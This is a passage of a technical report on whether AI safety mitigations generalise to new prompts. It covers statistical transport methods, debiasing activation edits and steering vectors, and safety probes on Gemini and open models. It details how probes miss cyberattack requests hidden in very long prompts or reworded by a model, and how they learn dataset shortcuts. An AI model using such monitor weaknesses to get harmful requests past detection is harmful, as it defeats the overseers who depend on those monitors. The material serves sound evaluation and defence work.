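The loss is small when the source already resembles the target. In *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest*, Ling, Jreich and colleagues (2022) compared two drug combinations in the records of 752 patients receiving their second treatment for metastatic breast cancer. They weighted the result to represent 3,109 patients eligible for a first treatment. The two groups scored 0.81 on a similarity index from 0 to 1, where values above 0.8 indicate highly similar populations. One combination's rate of death or worsening disease was 1.11 times the other's before weighting and 1.12 times afterwards. The 95% confidence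 interval widened only slightly, from 0.93–1.32 to 0.90–1.39.

Applying a trial's result to another population loses more precision the more the two populations differ. White (2025), in *Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention*, weighted a trial of 8,756 students in 59 English and Welsh schools to match national surveys of English students from 2004 to 2021. In the trial, 58% of the students had never smoked, compared with 94% in the 2021 survey. The upper end of the confidence interval for the effect was 1.57 times the lower end when the trial was weighted to the 2004 survey, and 2.13 times for the 2021 survey. Estimates from a benchmark can lose precision in the same way as users change what they ask.

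### The same effect on which scale?

Whether an effect carries over also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. A mitigation that halves the rate of harmful answers lowers a 40% rate by 20 percentage points, but a 4% rate by only 2.

Whether a mitigation has the same relative effect in two settings can depend on whether the evaluator counts harmful or safe answers. In the same example, the mitigation halves the share of harmful answers in both settings, but it raises the share of safe answers from 60% to 80% in one, a factor of 1.33, and from 96% to 98% in the other, a factor of 1.02.

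White's study analyses a trial of a programme that trained influential students to discourage their friends from smoking. The odds ratio, which is the odds of smoking weekly with the programme divided by the odds without it, was 0.85 in the trial (confidence interval 0.71–1.02) and between 0.88 and 0.90 after weighting to surveys from 2004, 2014 and 2021. The odds ratio changed little over those 17 years, but the share of students who smoked weekly fell from 3.6% to 0.2%. An odds ratio of 0.9 means three or four fewer weekly smokers per 1,000 students at the higher rate, but one fewer per 5,000 at the lower rate. A school deciding whether to pay for the programme would care more about these reductions than about the odds ratio.

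An odds ratio can also change with the mix of prompts, even when the mitigation works equally well on each type. Suppose a mitigation lowers the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 50% on one type of prompt and from 50% to 20% on another. The odds ratio is 0.25 for each type, but on an equal mix of the two, where the rate falls from 65% to 35%, it is 0.29. If the target contains only one of the types, the odds ratio there will be 0.25 instead of 0.29, although the rate falls by 30 percentage points in every case.

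According to Adamson and colleagues, the choice of scale also affects which features an analyst must adjust for. To carry over a difference in rates, the analyst needs to adjust only for features that change the size of that difference and are distributed differently in the target. Adjusting for others can make the estimate less precise. A selection diagram can't identify these features on its own, because it shows what causes what but not how the effects combine.

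The difference in percentage points is usually the better scale for a final decision about a mitigation, since it shows how many harmful answers the mitigation prevents. But the ratio may be more likely to stay constant across settings. An evaluator can use both by applying the ratio from the benchmark to the target's rate of harmful answers without the mitigation, which is often easy to measure, to estimate the difference there.

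### Units, treatments, outcomes and contexts

*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) summarises Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman's 2023 framework, which follows Shadish, Cook and Campbell in dividing external validity into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. According to the summary, most research on external validity has dealt with new populations, where reweighting can help.

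Results are harder to carry over to new contexts because a trial usually covers few of them. A trial of 5,000 patients in one hospital has a large sample of patients but only one hospital. Adamson and colleagues point out that a drug's measured effect can include the effects of later treatments, which vary between health systems. In a test of a mitigation, the model is part of the context, so running a benchmark of 5,000 prompts on one model tests the mitigation in only one context.

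*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* is mainly about how results can differ between an experiment and ordinary life even when the individuals, treatments and outcomes are the same. An experiment can draw people's attention to details they would ordinarily overlook. Language models that recognise a test pose a similar problem.

Egami and Hartman also propose methods for the more modest goal of predicting only whether the effect in the target is positive or negative. The mitigation with effects of −20 on short prompts and −4 on long ones reduces harm in any mixture of the two, so a developer who only wants to know whether it helps doesn't need to know the mixture. This goal also avoids the problem of scale, because the direction of the effect is the same whether it is expressed as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

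Predicting only the sign of an effect still requires an assumption about untested cases. If the effect on long prompts were +5 instead of −4, the mitigation would have no average effect in a target with 80% long prompts and would be harmful on average in one with more. Knowing the sign is also not enough to judge whether the benefit outweighs drawbacks such as the loss of useful answers.

### How researchers use these methods

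In *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to December 2024 and found 64 studies that had transported an effect. Only 20 aimed to answer a practical question, while the other 44 mainly introduced or refined a method. Of the 20 applied studies, 12 used inverse-odds weights and only five used targeted maximum likelihood estimation, a doubly robust method. Twelve reported no specific approach to choosing features, and only seven discussed overlap.

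Newer guidance is stricter. Under the framework by Adamson and colleagues, which the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology endorsed in May 2026, researchers should assess whether the conditions are plausible before they calculate anything. If important effect modifiers are missing or the settings differ too much, researchers should not transport the effect. They can instead describe the differences between the settings, ask experts how much these matter, or collect new data in the target.

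Researchers who do go ahead should test how sensitive the answer is to an unmeasured difference. One method Adamson and colleagues recommend is a tipping-point analysis, which calculates how large an error would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a developer needs a reduction of at least 5 points in the evenly split target, where the estimated effect is −12. If the estimated effect on short prompts is right, the effect on long prompts would have to be above +10, instead of the estimated −4, for the mitigation to miss that requirement. A reader can then judge whether such an error is likely.

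The most direct check is to compare a transported estimate with the effect observed in the target. Of the applied studies in the 2025 review, 11 had at least some treatment and outcome data from the target, and six of those made this comparison in some form. Three calculated how much of the gap between the settings the measured features could explain. For example, if the effect were −20 in the source and −9 in the target, and the transported estimate were −12, the features would explain 8 of the 11 points, or 73%.

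### Predictions that researchers could check

The Moving to Opportunity experiment had different effects in the five US cities where it ran. More than 4,600 low-income families in public housing joined the trial from 1994 to 1998. *Housing mobility protects against alcohol use for children with socioemotional health vulnerabilities* describes three groups. One received counselling and vouchers for renting in neighbourhoods where fewer than 10% of households were poor, another received vouchers they could use anywhere, and the third received none. An official evaluation in 2003 concluded that five sites, with innumerable differences between them, were too few to show why the effects varied.

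*Double Robust Estimation of Encouragement-design Intervention Effects Transported Across Sites* (Rudolph and van der Laan, 2015) presents estimators for this problem and applies them to the experiment. Rudolph's later talk, *Bringing context into focus* (2018), describes the test for Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers used the full data from Boston, but not the outcomes from Los Angeles, to predict how the vouchers would affect school dropout among adolescents in Los Angeles. After they accounted for differences between the two groups of families, the prediction was similar to the observed effect.

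The method failed for the mental health outcomes. Differences in population did not help explain why the effect on major depression varied between cities, and the assumptions for transport did not hold for generalised anxiety disorder. A result may therefore carry over for one outcome but not another, even within the same experiment.

Rudolph attributes a successful prediction mainly to composition (differences between the people) and a failed one mainly to context (differences between the places). The second inference holds only if the researchers recorded every relevant characteristic of the families. If they missed one, the prediction could fail even if the cities made no difference.

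Two trials of 17OHP-C, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, are a harder case. Both followed the same protocol, giving weekly injections of the drug or a placebo to pregnant women who had already had a premature birth. The first trial, published in 2003, included 463 women in the United States. Premature births occurred in 36.3% of the treated group and 54.9% of the placebo group. The second, published in 2020, included 1,708 women in nine countries and found rates of 23.1% with the drug and 21.9% with the placebo. The manufacturer withdrew the drug from the market.

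The leading explanation was that women in the first trial were at higher risk and had more to gain. *Clarifying contradictions* (Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by estimating what each trial's result would have been in the other trial's population. The analysis used a doubly robust estimator with machine learning to adjust for measured characteristics, such as previous premature births. If those characteristics explained the conflict, each trial's adjusted result should have matched the other trial's actual result.

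Neither trial's transported result matched what the other trial had found. The first trial's effect was still a reduction of 18.6 points when transported to the second population, although the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 55.9 to an increase of 8.8. The second trial's effect became an increase of 5.2 points when transported to the first population, with an interval from a reduction of 17.3 to an increase of 18.1. Virkud and colleagues suspect that one of the conditions for transporting results did not hold, perhaps because nobody had measured an important effect modifier.

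Comparing relative reductions does not resolve the conflict either. The drug reduced the risk by about a third in the first trial. The same relative reduction in the second trial would have been about 7 points, which is outside that trial's confidence interval (a reduction of 3.0 points to an increase of 5.3).

This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to transport a mitigation's effect using a few recorded features of prompts. The two trials used the same drug, dose, protocol and definition of premature birth, and the researchers had detailed records of each participant. The wide intervals are also a concern. Without the second trial, an analyst who transported the first trial's result would have had an estimate of −18.6 points but no strong evidence that the drug worked in the new population.

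Larger comparisons suggest that predictions quickly become less accurate as places differ more. *From Local to Global* (2019) uses a natural experiment found almost everywhere, in which parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect in many countries and years, predict it in one place from data in another, and check the error. When the two places differed by half a standard deviation in measured characteristics, the prediction error was about as large as the effect. That is not an extreme difference. If prompts in a benchmark average 100 words with a standard deviation of 60, a target with an average of 130 words differs by that much.

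Who delivers a treatment can also matter. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Eva Vivalt, 2020) compared evaluations of many types of development programme and found that the effects of similar programmes varied widely. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after Vivalt accounted for study size. A small trial run by its designers may therefore poorly predict what happens when a large organisation takes over.

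Repeating a trial at several sites doesn't guarantee a good prediction for other sites if the ones tested are unusual. Hunt Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The company Opower had tested these letters in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first 10 sites to predict savings at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Electricity companies in more environmentally minded areas had adopted the programme earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies had also started with households that used a lot of energy, which had more to save.

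The places that try a programme first are often places where it works well, which Allcott calls site-selection bias. The same could happen with a safety mitigation if its developers first publish results for the models and prompts on which it performed best.

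## Do edits to a model's activations keep working when the prompts change?

Karvonen and Marks built an edit against hiring bias from short synthetic prompts, and it also worked on real résumés and company descriptions. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, however, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found that a model with their edit on rejected nearly every applicant once the prompt presented the applicant's details as a list. Steering vectors usually keep some of their average effect when prompts change, but they push many individual answers the wrong way.

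### How bias returned in the hiring study

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real IT résumés and gave each one names suggesting a Black or White, male or female candidate. The model then decided whether to interview each candidate. Since only the names differed, any gap in interview rates between the groups measures bias.

The simple setting followed earlier studies and left out details about the employer. For the realistic setting, the researchers added the company's name, job locations and text about its culture from the careers pages of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. In some versions they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

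Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions: a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, a warning against discrimination in either direction that mentioned legal consequences, a request that the model check its assessment for hidden assumptions, or a long statement of fair-hiring principles. The warning came from the research behind Anthropic's *DiscriminationEval*, a set of test decisions on which simple prompting had nearly eliminated discriminatory outputs.

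Averaged over the four instructions, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points in the simple setting to 11 points with Meta's details. The gap reached 10 points in Gemma-3 12B but only 2 in Gemma-2 27B. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. With Meta's details, Mistral's racial gap was 4 points under the legal warning but 15 under the request to check for hidden assumptions.

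The published tables list bias only with an instruction present, so they show how much bias remained but not how much the instructions removed. The instructions may have become less effective in the realistic setting, or the company details may have created more bias for them to remove.

An evaluator could have listed company details as a possible effect modifier, since real hiring prompts contain them, but predicting how they would combine with other features was much harder. In three commercial models, adding Meta's details to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the model answered only yes or no. The gaps mostly disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also demanded top candidates.

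Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the bias, but when they deleted it, the bias stayed about the same size. They also tried to predict from the models' activations which instructions would fail, but the results were inconsistent.

Other researchers have found instructions similarly unreliable. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested several prompt-based methods, and none consistently reduced bias across models, tasks and demographic groups. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked older models either to explain their hiring decisions or to uphold diversity and fairness. Neither request reliably reduced gender bias, and asking for explanations made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

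### Building the edit

As an alternative, Karvonen and Marks applied concept editing to four models whose activations they could access. At each layer, they took the usual difference between the average activations of two groups of synthetic decision prompts, which differed in the person's race or gender. They then divided each component of this difference by its standard deviation, $\sigma$, and rescaled the resulting direction to length one.

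While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation $h$ to the midpoint between the groups, for race and gender at once:

$$h' = h - \sum_{d \in \{\text{race, gender}\}} \big(\langle h, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d.$$

Here $u_d$ is the direction for concept $d$, and $b_d$ is the midpoint along it. The edit applies to every token at every layer. Dividing by $\sigma$ stops numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons from dominating the direction. In the Gemma-3 models, this reduced the damage to general knowledge.

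The synthetic prompts came from 116 templates in the *DiscriminationEval* research. The templates are each about a paragraph long and cover decisions such as hiring and credit. None of the résumés or company descriptions was used to compute the directions.

Both groups end up at the same point, so the formula doesn't depend on which group the model favours. This helps when the direction of bias can change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models and found that racial bias in hiring had reversed across model generations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description. A steering vector that always pushed towards one group would increase the bias wherever the model already favoured that group.

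### What happened on real résumés

With the edit on, the racial and gender gaps averaged over the four instructions were below 2.5 points in every model and setting, and most were below 1 point. Mistral's racial gap with Meta's details fell from 11 points to less than 1.

The edit also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. They acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region. But the edit targeted race and was built from other prompts, and it removed most of the gap between the two groups of résumés, which suggests that the models were responding to race.

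The edit carried over even though the synthetic prompts contained no full résumés or company descriptions. This was apparently because the models represented race and gender similarly enough in both settings.

The 2.5-point limit applies only to the averages, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Under the legal warning, Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by 8.6 points without the edit and the other candidates by 4.5 points with it. Under the request to check for hidden assumptions, the same model's gender gap grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points with the edit on. That increase is only four more candidates out of 222, so it could be chance.

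Karvonen and Marks also checked what the edit did to the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

On simple prompts, the edit changed no model's overall interview rate by more than 1.8 points, but in the realistic setting with Meta's details, it raised Gemma-3 12B's rate from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but the numbers for this model don't fit that explanation. Its rate rose from 48% to 67% for White candidates and from 59% to 67% for Black candidates, whereas closing the gap alone would have left the overall rate between 48% and 59%. A company that checked for side effects only on simple prompts would have missed this change.

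The study covers one industry, two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts lack detailed job descriptions. It also reports race and gender separately, which could hide bias against a particular combination of the two. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. Such gaps would partly cancel out when comparing all Black candidates with all White candidates.

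### An edit that broke on a bulleted list

Nguyen and Tan worked with two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented short profiles of college and job applicants, with names suggesting an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. For each set of qualifications, they counted an acceptance by the model as 1 and a rejection as 0, then took the standard deviation across the four groups. Their bias score is the average of these standard deviations, multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two.

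To locate race in the activations, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that copying that part of one applicant's activations into another's changes the decision as if the names had been swapped. For Gemma, copying along 500 directions produced the expected decision up to 85% of the time. The edit then gave every applicant the same average value along those directions.

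On the prompts Nguyen and Tan used to find the directions, Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 for college admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. The directions found with admissions prompts also worked on hiring prompts, where the score fell from 7.3 to 2.7 and the acceptance rate rose by only 4 points.

When the admissions profiles were presented as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the bias score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but the acceptance rate also fell from 41% to 4%. The lower bias score is weak evidence of another success, because a model that rejects almost everyone has little room to discriminate.

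In another test, the prompt stated the applicant's race. The edit lowered the score from 22.3 to 4.8, but replacing the whole activation with an average lowered it almost as much, to 5.1, so targeting the race directions made little difference. In LLaMA, the edit did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

The list prompt changed the original's layout, but it also raised the university's acceptance rate from 1% to 20% and replaced "Be very selective" with "Consider carefully". Either the layout or the selectivity could have changed the edit's effect. An evaluator could have listed both features beforehand, but would need to vary them separately to find out which one mattered.

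The two edits also differ in many ways:

| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 and 3 billion parameters |
| Prompts for finding the concept | 116 templates | One template per task |
| What the edit changes | One direction each for race and gender | 500 directions for race in Gemma |
| How they found it | Difference between group averages | Training to reproduce changed decisions |
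| Where it applies | Every token and layer | Last token, one layer |

The number of directions probably explains the contrast. Each activation in Gemma 2B has 2,048 numbers, so 500 directions make up almost a quarter of the space. When Nguyen and Tan removed 500 random directions on the original admissions prompts, the model rejected everyone. Changing that much of an activation can break a decision whatever the directions represent. A large edit may be especially disruptive at the last token, since the model's answer comes directly from it.

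The choice of source prompts could also matter, because a search that uses one template may pick up features of that template along with race. Averaging over many templates tends to cancel those features out. Larger models may also represent race more consistently.

Neither study tested these explanations one at a time. Nguyen and Tan chose the number of directions that reduced bias most in their original settings, which may not be the number that works best in other settings. A useful next experiment would apply Karvonen and Marks's method to Gemma 2B and test it on the bulleted lists.

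### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably steering vectors work in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They measured how much the model's preference for the answer showing the trait rose as they increased the steering vector's strength.

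For several traits, the edit had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this, because an edit that raises the preference by 3 units on 60% of questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 40% still produces an average gain of 1 unit.

Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. For some traits, steering worked better when the target answer was option A, and for others when it was option B. It also tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". These differences appeared even though the researchers had balanced both features in the data they used to build the vectors.

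Researchers already knew that models tend to favour certain answer positions, so they could easily have listed position as a possible effect modifier. But they could not have inferred from this which position would help for which trait. For many traits, most of the variation between questions remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues accounted for position and wording.

They also applied the vectors to prompts with added text that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The text was in either the user's message or the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Traits that were easy to steer with the original prompts generally stayed easy to steer. The rank correlation between steerability on the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean that the traits kept exactly the same order.

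On average, steering was weaker in the changed prompts, especially for Qwen. The correlations don't measure this drop, because they would be 1 even if every effect had halved.

Steering vectors carried over somewhat better when the model's unsteered behaviour was similar in both settings. An evaluator can measure this similarity before trying the vector in the new setting, but it was a weak predictor. The correlation between the difference in unsteered behaviour and how well the vector carried over was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Developers most need a mitigation where the model behaves worse than it did in their tests, and this pattern suggests that vectors carry over less well there.

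### Predicting reliability from activations

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts used to build steering vectors but kept the test prompts the same (*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). They tried seven types of prompt, which used different combinations of instructions, worked examples and answers already filled in. All seven produced vectors that moved answers in the intended direction on average across 36 sets of questions, and none was clearly best. But about a third of answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the trait.

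Vectors for the same trait often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The vectors still tended to succeed and fail on the same traits, so Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the model represents each trait. They found two useful predictors of success.

**Directional agreement** measures how closely the activation differences from the training examples point the same way. Each example gives the difference between two activations, one with the answer that shows the trait and one with the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average of these differences, and directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each difference and that vector. If the differences point in many directions, they largely cancel out, and their average is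 much shorter than the individual differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer follow-up, reports that the individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the traits that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.

**Separability** measures how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the steering direction. Braun uses the discriminability index

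$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two groups of activations, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 2 units apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily, so no single push suits most examples.

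Vectors that scored higher on either measure tended to have larger effects and move fewer answers the wrong way. Collecting more examples probably would not make a poor vector work well, because about 150 examples were enough to determine the vector's direction for most traits.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this work to six models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the strength of steering, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either differences between datasets or differences between layers.

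That is a good result for such a simple measure, but the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. Braun also used only one format for the test prompts. A developer can use these predictors to predict that a vector will be unreliable even in the source, but neither study shows that they predict what happens when the prompts change. The evidence is also correlational, and Braun and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to edits such as Karvonen and Marks's, which do more than add a constant vector.

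### Steering on unfamiliar tasks

Developers often build a steering vector with one kind of task and use it for another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing traits. The researchers built them from prompts designed to bring out a style, then applied them while the model summarised texts and wrote emails. The traits became significantly weaker in these tasks. Traits that affect a text's overall structure and style were the easiest to steer, while unusual styles and those expressed only in particular places were the hardest. A developer who knows what the model will be used for can identify the task and the type of trait beforehand, but not how much the trait will weaken.

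*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines a trait more closely related to safety: whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a cue in the prompt. It compares vectors across several types of cue and several datasets. The size of a vector's effect depended mainly on the setting where it was applied, and much less on the setting where it was trained. Some vectors that had no effect in their training setting worked in another.

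Similarity between the vectors' directions did not reliably explain these results. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors for different cues pointed in similar directions, but a vector from one dataset worked on other datasets even though it did not resemble their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately similar yet had no effect. A developer choosing a steering vector may therefore learn more from even a small test on prompts from the target than from a close match between directions.

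## Do activation probes keep working when the prompts change?

A probe only reads activations, so it can't ruin a model's answers as Nguyen and Tan's edit did. It fails by missing harmful prompts or flagging harmless ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a simple probe missed about 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Results for other kinds of new prompt are less extreme. Probes often still rank most harmful cases above harmless ones, but an alarm threshold set on the original prompts works less well on new ones.

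### How a score becomes an alarm

To train a probe, a developer runs labelled prompts through the language model and saves the activations $h$ from a chosen layer. A linear probe has a list of weights $w$ and an offset $c$, which turn an activation into a score and then into a probability of harm:

$$s = \langle w, h\rangle + c, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $c$ to minimise the average of $-\log p$ over harmful examples and $-\log(1-p)$ over harmless ones, so a confident mistake raises this average a lot. Since every token has its own activation, the developer must also decide whether the probe uses only the last token's activation or combines scores from all tokens.

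Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed probe needs one. Some developers choose the threshold that gives the fewest errors on a validation set, weighting some errors more heavily, while others choose the one that flags a fixed share of harmless prompts, such as 1%.

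Suppose a developer is choosing between two thresholds. The lower one catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones, while the higher one catches 80% and flags 0.1%. On a validation set with 1,000 prompts of each kind, the lower threshold makes 100 errors and the higher one makes 201, so the developer picks the lower one.

In real use, perhaps 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful. The lower threshold now misses 5 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. The higher threshold would miss 20 and raise about 100 false alarms. The probe still ranks prompts as well as before, and each threshold has the same two error rates, but the share of harmful prompts has changed. A developer with a rough estimate of that share could have predicted the problem by reweighting the test results. Kramár and colleagues allowed for it by counting false alarms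 on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

Reweighting doesn't help when new prompts shift the scores. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. If a new format lowers every score by 1, the AUC stays at 0.98, but the probe catches only 37% of harmful prompts. If the format raises every score by 1, the probe catches 95% of harmful prompts but also flags 9% of harmless ones. The developer could fix either problem by collecting harmless prompts in the new format, which is usually easy, and using them to reset the threshold.

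### Why long prompts defeated the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with the contents of entire code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
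|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, scored by highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, scored by highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request contains 50 tokens that score +10 each, and the rest of the prompt's tokens score −1 each. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1, which is what a harmless prompt would score.

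An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The same problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. If the probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens get 99.9% of the weight in the short prompt but only about 5% in the long one. The long prompt's score is then about −0.4, still below the threshold.

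One redesign, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. The probe has several scoring rules and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each. Extra harmless text can't lower the maximum but can raise it, because in a prompt of nearly a million tokens, some harmless token is more likely to score high. An attention probe scored this way caught every long-context attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

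The researchers chose a compromise that takes the attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, while a harmful passage still stands out from the code around it.

Training the redesigned probes on short prompts alone worked about as well as training on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts did not fit into the processors' memory.

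Prompt length is an obvious possible effect modifier. But neither the training set nor the validation set contained long prompts, so overlap failed, and reweighting the short-prompt results could not have predicted the 99%. The redesign avoids this problem by relying on the assumption that a harmful request is concentrated in a short passage, however long the prompt is.

The selected probe did less well on other kinds of prompt. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks that a language model had reworded. No design was best on every test. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, used as a classifier, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long-context attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6% of the long-context attacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this research in Gemini.

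### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers can look for such failures before deployment by withholding an entire source of prompts from training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and ordinary emails and questions.

Standard cross-validation splits each dataset, so the probe is trained and tested on prompts from the same sources. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in this test. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, which uses a dataset excluded from training, its AUC fell to 0.912. Its chance of ranking a random malicious prompt below a random benign one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

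Part of that drop may come from how Fomin pooled the results. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the pooled AUC compares scores across all the datasets. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well.

Results varied widely between datasets. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks on AI agents in InjecAgent, but a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. The Llama probe detected 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. This spread is more worrying than the average drop for a developer who plans to use a probe on one new kind of prompt.

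### Features that identify the dataset

A probe can score well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin had 17 datasets after merging two closely related ones, and six contained only malicious prompts while five contained only benign ones. A probe that recognises the layout of corporate emails gets every prompt in a benign email dataset right without detecting anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from sparse-autoencoder features, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Such shortcuts are easiest to use when a dataset has a single label, but the gap between the two tests was still 12.5 points across five datasets with both kinds of prompt.

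To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin trained the probe on sparse-autoencoder features and compared its weights with and without each dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the probe trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.8 when the emails are left out and 0.1 when one attack dataset is left out. If no other omission lowers the weight further, its retention is 0.05, which means nearly all of its apparent value came from that attack dataset. A negative retention means the feature switched to indicating the other label.

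Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-3-27B. The share for Llama rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were clearly more common in malicious prompts, so a researcher who only compared how often features were active would have mistaken them for good evidence of an attack.

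Removing all 14 of these shortcuts changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't attribute the drop in AUC to them. Retention is more useful for deciding which features to trust when explaining an alarm than for repairing the probe.

Seven standard fixes did not close the gap either. They included reweighting the examples, balancing the two labels and training a classifier on features that conceal a prompt's source. Their effects on average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

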